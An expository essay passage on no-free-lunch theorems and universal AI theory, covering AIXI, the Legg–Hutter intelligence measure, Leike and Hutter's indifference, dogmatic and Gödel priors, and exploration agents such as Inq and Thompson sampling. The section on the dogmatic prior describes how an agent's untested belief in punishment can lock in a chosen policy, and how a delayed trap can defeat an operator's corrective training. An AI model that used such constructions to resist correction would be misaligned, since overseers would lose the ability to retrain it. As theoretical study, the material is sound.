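Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check it. The theorem's condition on the number of inputs is easy to meet, since 40 yes-or-no features allow about a trillion inputs. But the rival program that makes no errors may ignore the data and always give the answers for that one labelling. As in Putnam's proof, the learner does worse than a specialised program that somebody could design only after knowing the problem.

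### Most labellings have no pattern

The most common reply to Wolpert is that he averages almost entirely over problems that nobody could learn. A labelling can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and at most about one string in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 digits shorter than the string itself. Nearly all the others have no more pattern than a record of coin tosses.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into their own no-free-lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also be used to compress them. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so a classifier with a short description can rarely predict them much better than chance. If a million binary labels are random, a classifier with a 10,000-digit description can almost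 never save more than about 10,000 digits, or 1% of the total. The researchers then used trained networks to compress the real labels of two standard image collections and most of a varied group of data tables. The savings were far too large for the labels to be random.

Averaging uniformly also assumes that past observations are no help in predicting new ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under a uniform distribution, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. In a 1995 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, R. Bharat Rao and colleagues described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

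Wolpert accepts that the real world is not like this, but he argues that this alone does not favour any particular algorithm. If we average over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over all problems, all algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption up a level, since the uniform average over distributions also needs justification. They seem right that Wolpert has not shown all learners to be equal in any sense that should affect a choice between them. But his more modest claim that mathematics alone cannot show that one learner will do better than another on real-world problems still holds.

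### Giving simple problems more weight

Solomonoff's approach to prediction suggests a different average, in which a labelling whose shortest program has ℓ digits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−ℓ). Lattimore and Hutter proved that learners no longer all have the same average error under such a weighting. The labelling that gives every input a 1 keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, so a learner that has seen only 1s does better by guessing 1 again. Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some learner's average error is below 1/2.

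Their main theorem is stronger. It concerns a learner that finds the simplest labelling consistent with its training data and uses it to classify everything else. If coin tosses decide which inputs it sees, and these are a small share of the total, its error rate is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of training examples),

leaving aside some constants. A labelling with a 1,000-digit program would need about 100,000 examples to bring the error rate down to 2%. No program can carry out this method exactly, since no program can always find the simplest labelling, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software.

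For search the gain is much smaller. Everitt and colleagues proved that optimisers differ under the simplicity weighting, but also that for every computable optimiser there is a constant c above zero such that

expected number of evaluations to find the maximum ≥ c × |X|.

Therefore, no optimiser can beat random search by more than a constant factor as the space grows. The proof uses the optimiser's own code to construct a bad case, much as a diagonal argument does. A short program can run the optimiser on every possible function and print the one on which it does worst. That function is only slightly more complex than the optimiser, so its share of the weight stays fixed as the space grows. For an optimiser with a 100-bit program, c is around 2^(−100), and the bound requires at most one evaluation until the space has about 10^30 points.

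Some simple functions are hard for every optimiser to maximise, even though a simple pattern is enough to make a sequence predictable in the long run. Suppose f is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. Describing such a function among a million points takes only about 20 bits for the location, plus a constant. But the 0s give no clue to where the 1 is, so if every location is equally likely, any optimiser needs about 500,000 evaluations on average. The simplicity weighting always gives these functions some fixed share of the total, so the linear bound holds even for an uncomputable optimiser.

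Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks themselves favour simple patterns. They generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Training was not the only cause, because untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced repetitive strings of 0s and 1s far more often than irregular ones. In another test, the researchers arranged the columns of data tables as pixels and gave them to small networks designed for images. The networks still predicted well on new rows, although the tables had no spatial structure.

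These tests measured particular kinds of simplicity, such as short formulas and repeated blocks. Still, they help explain how one type of network can succeed on many unrelated problems. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for simplicity is another assumption about P(f), and so is consistent with his theorems. He is right, but this assumption covers a great many problems, whereas people usually cite the theorems to argue that each problem needs its own specialised learner.

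### Justifying a learner relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods without making any general assumption about the world. In their view, the theorems treat a learner as a rule that takes only data, while many real methods also require a model, which in the simplest case is a set of candidate classifiers that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With K candidates and n independently drawn examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

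√(ln K / (2n)),

whatever the true labelling is. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples this is 1.9 percentage points, the same as Hedge's regret per round with as many rivals and rounds. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the *most* training errors, comes equally close to the worst candidate.

Wolpert's theorem nevertheless gives both methods an average error rate of 1/2. The two results are compatible because under the uniform average, with enough examples, the best and worst candidates are themselves both close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. (The bound counts errors on all inputs and Wolpert counts only unseen ones, but with 40 yes-or-no features and up to a million evenly drawn examples the two error rates differ by less than one in a million.)

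These bounds mean that, in this example, the opposite method can never beat the sensible one by more than 3.7 percentage points, whereas the sensible method can win by almost 100 if one candidate is always right and another always wrong. In Wolpert's average, the sensible method's few large wins offset its many narrow losses. Wolpert speculated that a lopsided pattern like this might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite.

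He also objects that such guarantees fix the true labelling and average over the data one might have drawn. A researcher instead has one set of data and an unknown labelling, and cannot say how likely the chosen classifier is to be good without some assumption about P(f). This does limit what the guarantee means, but it gives no reason to pick the candidate that did worst.

As with Hedge's list of rivals, the justification is only as good as the model. Asking why anyone should trust the model leads back to David Hume's problem of justifying inference from past to future, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to solve. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity relative to a model, but not absolutely.

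Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning fits this account less well. A large network can represent almost any function, so the set of candidate functions rules out very little. The assumptions that make deep learning work come partly from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions. Nobody has written these assumptions down as a model that others could examine.

### What remains for an agent in unfamiliar situations

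The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation assume that later cases come from the same source as the training data. An agent whose goal also covers unfamiliar situations cannot rely on that assumption. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are strings of four binary digits, and the correct label is the first digit. Suppose the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0. Their labels are all 0, so the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on each of the other eight strings. If the training examples are chosen by coin toss instead, the simplest rule that fits is very likely to be the correct one.

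More data of the same kind would not help. With strings of 20 binary digits, the learner could see all 524,288 that begin with 0 and still be wrong on every other string. More computing time would not help either, because the learner is not competing with an adversary that tries to simulate it. Random guessing would bring the error rate on the unseen strings back to one half, but no lower. The agent needs either examples from the unfamiliar region, which it may have to go there to get, or a correct assumption about how that region resembles the familiar one. An agent that revises its goals has the same need, since it also has to predict what its actions will do.

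The agent's goal can still make some learners better than others, even under Wolpert's uniform average. His theorem for learning requires a loss function that treats the possible errors alike, and real goals often do not. Suppose an agent must classify unfamiliar situations as safe or dangerous, with a loss of 10 for mistaking danger for safety and a loss of 1 for the opposite mistake. If each situation is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, always answering "dangerous" gives an average loss of 0.5 per situation, while always answering "safe" gives 5. Caution is therefore the better policy even in a world without patterns. But the cautious agent also avoids every unfamiliar situation that is safe, and it cannot use its data to identify those situations unless it assumes some link between them and the ones it knows.

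## Universal priors that make an ideal agent fail

An agent in an unfamiliar situation has to assume something about how that situation resembles familiar ones. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more weight to simpler ones, so it seems to supply such an assumption without favouring any particular kind of problem. Solomonoff induction uses a universal prior for prediction. This works well, at least in principle, and the choice of programming language in which to measure simplicity hardly matters. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, applies the same idea to action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for action the choice of language can matter enormously, and described their results as "entirely negative".

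### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Write a for an action of AIXI's and e for the percept that follows it, an observation together with a reward r between 0 and 1. An environment ν assigns a probability to every series of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all the environments:

ξ(e₁...eₜ | a₁...aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁...eₜ | a₁...aₜ),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν in some universal programming language. (As with Solomonoff's Q, the sum also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below.) After a history h, AIXI takes the action

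argmax_a Σ_e max_a′ Σ_e′ ... (r + r′ + ...) · ξ(e, e′, ... | h, a, a′, ...).

Each "max" stands for a choice the agent will make, and each Σ runs over the percepts that might follow. AIXI therefore compares all possible plans for the rest of its lifetime. If that lifetime is infinite, later rewards count for less and less so that the total stays finite.

No program can implement AIXI exactly. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. The difficulty is recognising ties, because better and better estimates of two actions' values may never reveal whether the values are exactly equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem and is limit-computable.

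Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned AIXI into a measuring stick. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Let V(π, ν) be the average reward per step that policy π can expect in environment ν, with later steps counting for less if the agent discounts them. The intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν).

This equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture, which AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score by definition, provided it and the measure use the same programming language. A computable policy can get arbitrarily close to that score by storing a table of AIXI's first k actions for every possible history, although no general procedure could fill in the table.

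Some critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Leike and Hutter make a different criticism, that even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

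### Why a bad language does less harm in prediction

Any universal language can run programs written in any other, with the help of an interpreter of fixed length. If U and V are two such languages, the probabilities that they give to a string x therefore differ by at most a constant factor:

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x).

If the interpreter has a thousand digits, a predictor using the worse language incurs at most a thousand extra bits of loss over an endless sequence. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists therefore treat the choice of language as largely insignificant. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice can make the bound on the loss arbitrarily large, though always finite.

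A predictor recovers because it sees the correct digit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a false belief keeps it from trying an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct the belief.

False beliefs are easy to build into a universal prior. Take any universal mixture ξ and any environment ρ from the same class, and form

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ,

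where q is positive, q′ is not negative and the two add up to at most 1. The new mixture still gives some weight to every environment, so it is universal too. It corresponds to a language in which ρ has a very short program. In this way a single environment can receive 99% of the weight, or 99.9%.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. In the new language every program must begin with m extra digits, s₁ to s_m. If sₖ is 1, the language swaps the agent's kth action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

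A universal prior weights programs as if coin tosses had produced them, so each action has an even chance of being swapped. Whatever the agent does, the environment in effect receives random actions. Experience does not help, because the agent cannot predict the next swap from earlier ones. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so all are optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

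This resembles Wolpert's uniform average, under which no learner is better than any other. It changes the weights but is not a diagonal construction, since nothing in it refers to the agent's own program. It also depends on the agent's lifetime, because if the lifetime grows while the language stays the same, the swaps stop after m steps and actions begin to matter. A predictor using a language with no programs shorter than m digits has a similar problem, because the usual bound on its mistakes is not useful for the first m digits.

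### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it can make agents with long or endless lifetimes follow almost any rule. Let V(π, ξ | h) be the average future reward of policy π after history h, under the mixture ξ.

*Theorem.* For every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history h in which the agent has followed π, if V(π, ξ | h) > ε, then π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′.

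The proof uses an imaginary environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and goes on doing so forever. Leike and Hutter call this trap "hell". The new prior is

ξ′ = (1/2)ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change. Their normalized weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Let ε be 0.01, and let V be V(π, ξ | h).

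| | Share of belief | Value of obeying π | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.9901 | V | 0 |
| Original mixture ξ | 0.0099 | V | at most 1 |
| Combined | 1 | V | at most 0.0099 |

Obeying is better whenever V is above 0.01. Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets only every third digit right. Its average reward is about 1/3, far above the threshold, so AIXI obeys. Over 3,000 digits AIXI gets 1,000 right, while guessing by coin toss would get 1,500 right on average.

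The agent does learn what it will earn by obeying π, and its estimate converges to the true figure of 1/3. But it never learns what would happen if it disobeyed. ν and ξ differ only in that case, so obeying gives the agent no evidence for one over the other. After a million steps it is still about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, as it was at the start.

AIXI reasons sensibly from its beliefs, since anyone who was 99% sure that an action led to eternal misery would avoid it and would not run experiments to check. But those beliefs have no basis in evidence. Leike and Hutter's result shows that a prior can give some weight to every computable environment and still be unreasonable for an agent. The agent fails because it stays confident in a claim that it will not test, not because its goal is to maximise reward.

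The construction is not diagonal, because ν contains a copy of a policy π and punishes the agent for departing from it, whereas a diagonal construction would punish the agent for following it. Someone chooses π in advance, and the prior then makes the agent follow it. All the harm comes from the weight the prior gives to ν.

Limiting an agent's computing power does not prevent this failure. Leike extended the theorem to Bayesian agents in general, as long as their hypotheses include traps and the weights on those hypotheses can be set freely. For example, a gambler might choose between two slot machines, where the left one pays an average of 0.1 per play and the right one pays 0.9. If the gambler is 99% sure that playing the right machine even once means never winning again, the expected payoff from trying it is at most 0.009 per play. The gambler therefore stays with the left machine forever,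 and needs only simple arithmetic to make that choice.

### Ways out of the dogma

The theorem does not apply once the agent's expected reward from following π falls below ε. The agent then loses little by deviating and may try something else, so an overseer might withhold all reward until the agent abandons π. But whoever designs the prior can set ε to a billionth, and then even an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep the agent following π.

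A very short horizon also helps in some tasks. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about its next reward, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". In the example above, the agent learns that π will get the next digit wrong two times out of three. On those digits it expects almost no reward from obeying π, so it tries the other answer. It receives a reward of 1, which is impossible under ν, and so permanently rules out ν. A short horizon doesn't help with the slot machines. Every play on the left machine is worth 0.1, so a gambler who thinks only one play ahead still never leaves it.

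A third possibility is to leave traps out of the prior. In an ergodic environment, an agent can always get back to any state it has left. Hutter proved that an agent whose prior covers only a standard class of ergodic environments, with finitely many states, eventually acts optimally whatever the prior's weights, if its horizon keeps growing. No punishment in such an environment lasts forever, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent will eventually find it worthwhile to risk one. Leike adds that the result fails if the horizon stays bounded, because a punishment that outlasts the horizon deters the agent as much as an eternal one. An agent with this prior is also no longer universal, since it assumes that no mistake is permanent, which is false for any agent that can be destroyed.

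People could also put the agent through a supervised learning phase before letting it act alone. An operator would override its choices and force it to try many different actions. This works against the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it, because one forced act of disobedience followed by one positive reward refutes ν.

However, a small change to the prior defeats the training. If ν punishes disobedience only after the first million steps, and training ends before then, the agent sees no evidence against ν. Describing this delay takes only a few dozen extra digits. A prior can also include false hypotheses that nobody could safely test, such as an environment just like ours except that destroying the sun brings enormous rewards. Training can therefore correct some bad priors, but people would need to know something about the prior to be sure they had trained the agent enough.

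Leike and Hutter themselves suggest adding deliberate exploration to AIXI, which has dangers of its own.

### How to make AIXI look stupid

The dogmatic prior also undermines the Legg–Hutter measure. For any fixed version of the measure, computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Such a policy can be built by storing the first actions of an agent that minimises reward, just as a near-perfect policy can be built from an agent that maximises it. If AIXI has a prior that is dogmatic about this low-scoring policy, its own score falls almost to the minimum.

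One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

This second construction *is* diagonal, since it uses the agent's own behaviour to decide what to punish. The environment's program can contain AIXI's first action as a fixed value, so it does not need to simulate AIXI, which no program could do. But the punishment affects the score only because the measure gives this environment so much weight. Under an ordinary language the same environment still exists, and so does its opposite, which rewards AIXI's first action and punishes the rest.

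For any computable policy, there is also a universal prior under which the policy scores close to the maximum on the measure. So for some choice of language, an agent that does nothing is nearly the most intelligent agent possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because whether AIXI is the best agent depends on the choice of language, which the theory leaves open.

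### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior. This means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy has it too. Suppose that some policy π lacks it, because a rival π̃ does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then differ, so there is a history h, possible under both, after which π takes one action and π̃ takes another. Build an environment that works as follows:

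1. Produce the percepts in h, one after another, whatever the agent does.
2. When h is over, look at the agent's next action.
3. If it is the one that π would take, give a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise, give 0 forever.

Here π does better than π̃, which contradicts the assumption.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. It reverses the diagonal environment that rewards an agent for doing anything except what its program chooses. For the rival, however, it is an ordinary diagonal attack, because it punishes the action the rival chooses. The construction depends on only one of π's actions, so the proof also covers uncomputable policies. Leike later extended the proof to randomized policies by rewarding an action that π takes with higher probability than π̃ does.

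Considering fewer environments probably wouldn't make Pareto optimality a useful standard, because buddy environments have only finitely many states and any class broad enough to interest a designer of general agents is likely to contain them. A policy that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal in the same sense as AIXI. Unlike the dogmatic prior argument, this one doesn't show how AIXI behaves, only that Pareto optimality is no reason to admire it.

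### The Gödel prior

Hutter also designed a computable relative of AIXI, called AIXItl, which relies on proofs. It has three limits: t steps of computing for each program it runs, programs of at most l digits, and proofs of at most length n. Each candidate program recommends actions and also states a value, which is a promise about how much reward its policy will earn. AIXItl works like this:

1. Go through all proofs up to length n in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA).
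2. Whenever one of them proves that a program of at most l digits never promises too much, add the program to a list.
3. At each step, run every program on the list for up to t steps and follow the one that promises the most.

In his thesis, Leike describes a programming language that leaves the list empty. It is an ordinary universal language, except that before processing the first k actions of a history, it spends k steps searching for a contradiction in PA. If it finds one, it outputs a promise of 2, although no policy can earn more than 1. If PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the language behaves exactly like the ordinary one.

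PA can prove that if it is inconsistent, then every program will at some point overestimate its reward. It follows that a PA proof that a given program never overestimates its reward would yield a PA proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA has no such proof, so no program gets onto the list. The list stays empty however large t, l and n are, which leaves AIXItl with no program to choose its actions.

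This is the only one of Leike's three bad priors whose proof relies on a diagonal argument, the one in Gödel's theorem. It is also hardly a prior at all, because the modified language gives every environment the same weight as before. The change would not affect AIXI itself. The failure concerns what one formal system can prove about two descriptions of the same thing.

A designer could repair AIXItl by adding "PA is consistent" to its axioms. Another language that looked for contradictions in the stronger system would then disable it again, much as each of the mechanist's improved machines had a new Gödel sentence it couldn't prove. But a designer would be unlikely to pick such a language by accident. Leike advises dropping the proofs. He calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated", because one can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI directly and stop whenever time runs out.

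### How unnatural the bad languages are

All three languages look contrived, and a natural reply is that sensible people would not use them. To make this precise, Leike and Hutter measured how hard it is to translate between each language and an ordinary reference language, U. Leike's thesis adds the figures for the Gödel prior. The entries are upper bounds in bits, ignoring a constant.

| Prior | To run the bad language on U | To run U on the bad language |
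|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) | 0 |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U written in U itself, and the other terms are the lengths of descriptions of the lifetime, the policy, the threshold and the axioms of PA.

Requiring both translations to be short would exclude only some of these priors. It would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime, since a lifetime of a million steps adds a million digits. It would also exclude dogmas that take a long program to state. But the simplest dogmas would meet the requirement, because the right-hand entry for the dogmatic prior is only 7 digits when ε = 0.01, and K(π) is tiny when π is "always do nothing". The Gödel prior would meet it easily.

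A short translation between languages limits the harm much better for prediction than for action. Suppose a 100-digit program can run the bad language on U. A predictor that uses U instead of the bad language then loses at most 100 extra bits. But the weight of the punishing environment can still rise from as little as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ under U to 99% under the bad language. That increase makes an agent that compares expected rewards obey, for life, a threat it would otherwise ignore.

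The test also presupposes a reference language, so it leaves open how to choose one. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid this choice. He reasoned that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. He therefore imagined universal computers emulating one another at random, and weighted each by how often it would turn up in the long run. These weights would not have favoured any computer in advance. But Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all computers, and he argued that, for the same reason, no other method can completely remove the dependence on a reference language. Restricting the process to a smaller set of computers may remove part of the dependence, but then somebody has to choose the set.

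Averaging over languages does not help either. Young proves that a predictor spreading its initial belief over all universal languages is always equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction in some single language, so choosing the weights in the average amounts to choosing a language.

Leike and Hutter's theorems prove that bad languages exist, but not how common they are. They don't show that a language people actually use, with no features designed to cause trouble, would make AIXI dogmatic, and such a language may well be safe. But anyone who recommends a particular language has to give reasons for trusting it beyond its universality.

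### How researchers state AIXI's optimality now

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) still introduces AIXI as Pareto optimal, which is correct but true of every policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they act in, and proves a more modest guarantee. When several such agents interact, and each gives the truth some weight from the start, each eventually acts almost optimally by the standard of its own beliefs.

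In 2005, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-authored, makes a narrower claim. It states that AIXI does not get the highest reward in each individual environment, but that "no other agent achieves higher expected reward under this prior". Leike and Hutter's results do not contradict this claim, because it is relative to a specified prior. The claim also holds for a dogmatic AIXI that predicts one digit in three, when expected reward is calculated under that agent's own prior.

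Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice, and they suggest addressing this by collecting as much varied data as possible and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This could weaken a dogma if the data record what happened to others who broke the rule. Such records would count against an environment that punishes everyone for disobedience, but not against one that punishes only the agent.

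Changing the goal would not remove the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to maximise many measures of success besides total reward. It also notes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in such a vast range of environments. If the agent's success depends on what it observes, a punishing environment can respond to disobedience with the observations the agent values least. An agent that revised its goals over time would face the same threat if it expected the punishment to be bad by its later standards too. It would escape only if its new goal made the threatened outcome acceptable, and even then it would not have learned that the threat was empty.

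## Environments that punish both exploring and not exploring

A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from ever trying the action that would correct its false belief. Making the agent explore is an obvious remedy, but an agent that keeps testing an inferior action keeps losing reward. If it stops testing, it will not notice if that action later becomes the better one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, used this dilemma to prove that no deterministic agent can come to act optimally in every computable environment. Later work found a randomised agent that can. But where some mistakes are permanent, exploring as thoroughly as that agent does will eventually destroy or disable it.

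### Three versions of eventual optimality

After a history h, let V*(h) be the average reward that the best possible policy can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Let V(π, h) be what policy π can expect. The shortfall of π is

V*(h) − V(π, h).

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment in some large class, here all computable environments. Asymptotic optimality has three main versions.

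| Version | What must shrink to zero | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 | Only ever smaller shortfalls |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Large shortfalls that become ever less probable |
| Weak | The average shortfall over all steps so far, with probability 1 | Large shortfalls that take up an ever smaller share of the time |

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

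All three versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable.

### A reward that appears after the agent stops looking

The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first world, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Suppose each reward counts 1% less than the one before. The next 29 steps then account for just over a quarter of the total weight.

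1. If an agent played down for 29 steps in a row again and again forever, its shortfall would be more than 1/8 at the start of every such run. It would not be strongly optimal.
2. A strongly optimal agent therefore makes only finitely many of these runs. Let T be a time after the last of them.
3. Build a second world that is the same as the first until T. After T, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 0, but anyone who plays down 29 times in a row gets 1 on the 29th play and on every later play of down.
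4. The agent never makes such a run after T, so both worlds look the same to it, and it never gets more than 1/2 per step. A policy of always playing down would be worth about 3/4. The shortfall stays at 1/4 or more forever.

The second world contains only the number T, so unlike the left-right environment, it does not have to run the agent's program. The proof therefore also covers agents that no program could implement, and more computing time does not help the agent. The world does not need to be hostile either, since an opportunity may happen to open just after the agent stops checking for it.

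For the weak version, Lattimore and Hutter used the left-right environment itself, which defeats any computable deterministic agent. Whether an uncomputable agent can do better depends on how far ahead it looks. If an agent of age t cares as much about the next t steps as about everything after them, a proper test of an action has to last about as long as the agent has already lived. Such tests would take up a fixed share of its life, so no deterministic agent of this kind is weakly optimal. But for a constant discount like the 1% above, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of environments and acts on the first one that fits its experience, and at step t it has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions.

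### Why AIXI stops exploring

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly optimal and extended the result to every fixed prior. Leike gives a short version of the proof. In one world, the first action gives a reward of 1/2, and the second leads to a period without reward that lasts for nearly all of the future that the agent's objective gives significant weight.

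Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. Each time, its real prospects would be close to 0. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its estimate of those prospects would also approach 0. But AIXI always gives the true world at least its original weight w, and in that world it could collect 1/2 at every step. It must therefore value its best plan at w/2 or more, which contradicts an estimate approaching 0. So at some point AIXI takes the detour for the last time. In a world that changes after that point, so that the second action gives a reward of 1 forever, AIXI's shortfall is 1/2 at every step, and averaging over time does not reduce it.

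Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It doesn't require a badly chosen prior, since it happens under every universal one.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action always gives 0 and 1/4 that it gives 1 from the start, and each reward counts 10% less than the one before. Trying the second action immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Another try would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts giving 1 at step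 101.

### Leaving exploration to chance

The up-down proof requires a time T after which the agent has certainly stopped testing. Random testing removes that certainty. If an agent starts a test at step t with probability 1/t, the expected loss from testing shrinks to zero, but the agent never stops testing. On average, it starts about 14 tests in the first million steps and 28 in the first trillion.

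Cohen, Catt and Hutter used this idea to design Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner", in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages. A fixed exploration schedule like 1/t would not be enough, because some opportunities come up so rarely that the agent might never test them. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq also decides again at each step whether to continue an exploratory expedition. If it committed to long expeditions, its prospects would drop sharply each time one began, as in step 1 of the up-down proof.

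Two older methods meet weaker standards. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for as long as it plans ahead, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this method is optimal in mean. If the agent draws a false environment that overstates the rewards, it finds out by acting on it. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. The method is not strongly optimal because the agent sticks with each draw for the full period, even when it is halfway through a pointless test and turning back would be better.

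The other method, BayesExp, acts like AIXI most of the time. When it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time, it spends a whole planning horizon gathering information. Tor Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

These agents all use explicit models of the environment, while most reinforcement learning in practice does not. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a similar result for AIQI, an agent that predicts only its own future reward. AIQI estimates from its history how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its shortfall eventually falls below ε and stays there. No deterministic agent can do this for ε below 1/4, the shortfall in the up-down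 proof. AIQI's predictors must include a correct account of how AIQI itself will behave, which its designers can ensure only with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. For a margin of 0.1 with rewards discounted by 1% per step, the theorem lets AIQI act randomly at most once in 10,000 steps. If it had to find the hidden reward in the up-down world by random choices alone, the chance of starting the necessary run at any given step would be less than 1 in 10¹²⁴. Leike and colleagues think guaranteed rates of learning are probably impossible for such large classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter themselves pointed out that people usually care about behaviour long before the limit, and that the world is not generally an adversary built around one agent's program. They made an exception for environments that contain other learning agents,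 where each side might keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

### Two doors

Exploration cannot help if the first mistake is final. Leike describes a pair of worlds, due to Hutter, that we can picture as each having two doors. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The agent must choose a door at the first step and can never go back.

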